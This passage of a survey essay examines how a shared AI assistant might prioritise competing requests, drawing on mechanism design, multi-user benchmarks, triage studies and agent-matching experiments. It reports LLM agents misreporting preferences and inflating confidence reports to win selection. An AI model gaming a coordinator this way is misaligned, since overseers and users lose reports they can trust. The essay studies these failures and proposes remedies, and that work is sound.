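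### Preferences revealed through work

The second paper's remedy is to make demonstrations matter to the people who give them. In what it calls a collegial mechanism, people earn a large enough part of their payoff through their own work, so a misleading demonstration costs them something. Each person's payoff is

*β* × (value of their own work) + (value of the robot's work)

where *β* is the weight of their own work relative to the robot's.

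Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each choose one kind of job and spend *β* weeks on it. The assistant then spends one week on the most popular kind. If there is a tie, it picks one of the tied kinds at random. A week of maps is worth 10 to Ben, a week of reports 9 and a week of slides 1. Ana chooses slides and Chloe chooses reports.

| Length of Ben's own work | Ben's payoff if he chooses maps, his true favourite | Ben's payoff if he chooses reports |
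|---|---|---|
| None, he only states a choice | 6.7 | 9 |
| 1 week | 16.7 | 18 |
| 3 weeks | 36.7 | 36 |

Choosing maps creates a three-way tie, which is worth (10 + 9 + 1)/3 = 6.7 to Ben on average. Choosing reports guarantees him a week of reports from the assistant, which is worth 9, so the lie gains him 2.3. But he loses 1 for every week of his own work, so by the third week the lie leaves him worse off.

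More generally, if payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, a person who gives a misleading demonstration loses at least *β* and gains at most *M*. Honesty is therefore everyone's best strategy under any rule if *β* > *M*, which in the example means 11 weeks of work. If payoffs aren't whole numbers, the condition is *β* > *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between anyone's best payoff and a lower one.

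A smaller *β* still helps. With three people voting on three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that one-third of possible preferences give a person some reason to lie when *β* is 0, but only one-ninth when *β* is 1. In their grid experiment, honesty became the best strategy once *β* exceeded 100. They also discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks within a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences.

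The remedy suits an assistant that helps people with work they mostly do themselves. If an agent does ten hours of work for every hour of Ben's, *β* is only about 0.1. People's work also reveals their favourite option better than a good compromise. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ana, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. Neither would choose the middle option, though its total of 0.8 is the highest. Fickinger and colleagues suggest having the robot carry out a person's choice only the first time they make it, so that people reveal their second and third choices too.

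### Following stated priorities

Language models can read a request without watching anyone work. Yang and colleagues tested how well 26 of them serve several people at once. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, treats the assistant as choosing an action *a* to maximise

∑ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*; *C*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ)

where *U*ᵢ is user *i*'s benefit, *C*ᵢ their private information, *p*ᵢ their level of authority and *w*ᵢ the weight they receive. The assistant must also obey rules about who takes precedence and who may see what.

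The benchmark has three tests. In the first, users give conflicting instructions, and the model must choose which to follow and carry them out. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to continue it. In the second, the model must share confidential information, such as salaries, only with authorised users. In the third, it arranges a meeting among people who may not mention all their constraints at first.

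| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Answering authorised users | Arranging meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
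| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

(All scores are out of 100. The table shows the four models with the highest averages and the one with the lowest.)

GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it failed to help many people who were entitled to an answer. Most models were worse at carrying out users' instructions when those instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.2 when they were compatible and 86.8 when they conflicted.

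These tests measure how well a model follows stated priorities. In the first, seniority and the company's goals determine the right answer, so a model can get full marks without considering who needs help most. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weighing different people's interests to future work. They also stress that the fixed hierarchy is part of the test, not a recommendation.

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses programs outside the model to enforce such priorities. One program looks up what each person may see, and another works out whose instructions take precedence. The model then writes each person's answer separately, without access to the others' conversations. A final program blocks any answer that contains protected information.

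This system leaked nothing in the Muses-Bench privacy test when run with four different models. The perfect score is partly due to the test's design, because the final program and the scoring both search for the same listed words and figures, and neither would detect a paraphrase that isn't on the list. The improvement in following instructions is more impressive. The weakest of the four models rose from 42.2% to 91.2% when instructions were compatible, and from 30.9% to 78.1% when they conflicted.

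The approach works for rules that someone can write down in advance. An office could use it to enforce each person's budget and let the model judge urgency only within those limits.

### Urgent wording

There is little direct evidence on whether exaggeration gets people more help from a language model. Yang and colleagues suspect that models without a clear rule may favour assertive wording, but the three tests don't measure this.

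*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) suggests that urgent wording can even reduce a model's effort. Models answered standard test questions with and without expressions of urgency, and nearly all of them used fewer tokens when the prompt was urgent. Their accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets of questions, and it rose for five of the six models on the hardest. Ben might get a shorter answer by writing "urgent". But the models answered one question at a time, so the study can't show whether the word would have put him ahead of Ana.

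Fan and colleagues also had simulated users demand protected information with claims of urgency and authority. Averaged over three prompt formats, a DeepSeek model without the extra programs withheld the information in 96% of cases under this pressure and 91% without it. The difference may be due to chance, and a model that resists demands for protected information may not resist demands for time.

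### Medical triage

Researchers have studied models' judgement of need most closely in medicine. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people on how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. When doctors had agreed that the patient should go to an emergency department immediately, ChatGPT Health recommended a less urgent option 52% of the time. These failures involved only two conditions and occurred mostly in cases of asthma attacks. In a separate test, it missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as strokes.

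When friends or relatives played down the symptoms, the advice changed in 13.3% of borderline cases, up from 3.3%, with slightly more than half of the changes towards less urgent care. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule one out. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues in which models rated marginalised patients as more urgent than others with the same clinical details.

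A model can give bad advice because it misjudges how likely an emergency is, or because it puts too little weight on missing one. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated these causes by asking models for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. If missing an emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer a patient whose probability of an emergency is *p* when

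*kp* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with *k* = 5 it is about 17%.

The models ranked patients well. Given one emergency and one other case, they assigned the emergency a higher probability 95–99% of the time. But their default thresholds differed widely, in ways that clinicians couldn't easily have predicted. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because the version in the original study was no longer available.

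An office could likewise tell its assistant how bad a missed deadline is compared with an unnecessary interruption. This would make the assistant's priorities clearer, but it wouldn't stop exaggeration, and a low threshold could encourage it. If *k* is 5, Ben only has to convince the assistant that there is a 17% chance his job is urgent.

Several studies suggest that presentation can affect a model's judgement:

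- *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient. Evidence that came after the patient's opening complaint did not improve their triage. If this is also true in an office, an exaggerated first sentence could matter more than the details that follow.
- *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* presented 67 aneurysm cases to three models in four ways. Claude gave a firm recommendation in every case written in the third person, but declined to commit in 13 when the patient described the case and expressed anxiety about treatment.
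- *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) described the same gas leak to Llama 3.2 in six languages. The model's urgency rating depended on the language, whereas people from different language groups largely agreed with one another.
- *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested messages from patients who sounded uncertain. On one set of questions, clinicians were right 83% of the time and five models between 61% and 81%, though those figures alone don't show how much the tone mattered.

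None of these studies tests the case that matters most for triage, in which people compete for an assistant's limited effort and some of those people exaggerate their needs.

### When agents make the claims

People may soon have their own AI agents request a share of the assistant's time. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested how honestly such agents report preferences. Five agents, all running on the same model (GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash), ranked five places, such as jobs or schools, and a rule matched each agent to one. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made it as easy as possible to find a lie that would get them a better place.

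One of the rules is deferred acceptance, in which each place provisionally goes to its highest-ranked applicant so far and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. Acceptances become final only at the end, so applicants can list their true favourite first without hurting their chances at later choices. Under the Boston rule, each acceptance is final immediately. If Ben lists a popular place first and misses it, his second choice may already have gone to someone who listed it first.

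| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest AI agents | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Deferred acceptance, adjusted for efficiency | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

(The comparison with people is looser in the last row, because the instructions differed.)

Under the Boston rule, the agents often misreported and often got a better place by doing so. A shared assistant with a strategy-proof rule might therefore get more honest reports from agents than from people, while agents could exploit a rule that rewards exaggeration more than people would. Letting the agents negotiate freely worked less well than using a good rule. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match, in which no applicant and place would both rather have each other, at least 86% of the time in every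 setting. When the agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, the figure never exceeded 60%.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, observed inflated claims directly. Six agents each offered an answer and reported, from 0 to 1, how confident they were that it was relevant. A coordinator selected the two with the highest reported confidence. When agents were rewarded for being selected, they raised their reports by an average of 0.218, and 95.8% of those that could reach the cutoff by doing so did.

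Penalising inaccurate reports helped only partly. The average increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. The penalty rises with the square of the exaggeration, so it is very small for a small lie. If an agent's true confidence is 0.60 and the cutoff is 0.65, adding 0.05 brings a penalty of only 0.05² = 0.0025 times the penalty's weight, while the reward for selection may be far larger.

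The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose has four parts:

1. The coordinator deducts the reward for being selected from the payments of the agents that receive it.
2. It charges agents for the value that others lose because of their reports, as in Harris and colleagues' auction for places in a queue.
3. It checks a random sample of answers, including ones it didn't select, and pays selected agents whose answers prove relevant.
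4. It also pays every agent in the sample for the accuracy of its reported confidence.

They prove that honesty is then each agent's best choice on average. In a test where agents could look up the expected payoff of each possible report, 0.8% crossed the cutoff dishonestly, compared with 75.3% under the accuracy penalty alone. A simpler version with just the first and last parts had a rate of 2.1%, and it more often made the selection that honest reports would have produced.

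The coordinator can check just 10% of answers if it multiplies the resulting payments by ten. The average payment stays the same, but individual payments become much less predictable. In the tests, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking, and more than half of the rounds had no checks.

This would be harder to use for claims of need, which are often impossible to verify. The coordinator must also know how much an agent gains from being selected and be able to take that gain back. If the only goal of Ben's agent is to finish his report by six o'clock, a deduction from its score may not change its behaviour. The office would have to take away something Ben values, such as credits for next week.

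### What an assistant can see

Unlike a welfare office, an assistant often sees people's work directly and can compare their past claims with what happened next. Suppose Ben marked 20 requests as urgent last month but opened only four of the results the same day, while Chloe marked five and opened all five results the same day. The assistant has good reason to take Chloe's next claim more seriously. Once Ben knows about the comparison, he can game it by opening every result immediately, as people do with other scores. The hours he has already put into a job are harder to fake, and collegial mechanisms rely on that kind of evidence.

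When Ramaswamy and colleagues added test results and examination findings to patients' own accounts, the share of non-urgent cases in which ChatGPT Health recommended too much care fell from 95% to 34%, but it didn't get better at recognising emergencies. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation of an outpatient clinic that included 120 patients whose symptoms looked mild but whose medical histories made them more urgent. The model moved 118 of them up the queue. That figure doesn't show whether it would have left patients with irrelevant histories where they were.

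The same evidence can be very private. To judge Ana's request for help before Thursday, an assistant might read an email about her hospital appointment. If Ben then asks why she went first, an honest explanation could reveal the appointment. Models also get worse at protecting private information as conversations go on. In Muses-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

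An office could reduce the risk by building on the separation in Harness-MU. One process would read Ana's files and pass on only an urgency score, and another would compare everyone's scores without access to the reasons behind them. But Ben could hardly challenge a score if he didn't know what it was based on, and an unusually high one might still start rumours.

An office could also let people decide how much to reveal. Everyone would get a basic share of the assistant's time without any inspection, and the assistant would read a person's files only if they asked for more. But if most people agreed to share their files, colleagues might assume that anyone who refused had been exaggerating their need, so people might eventually feel pressured to share.
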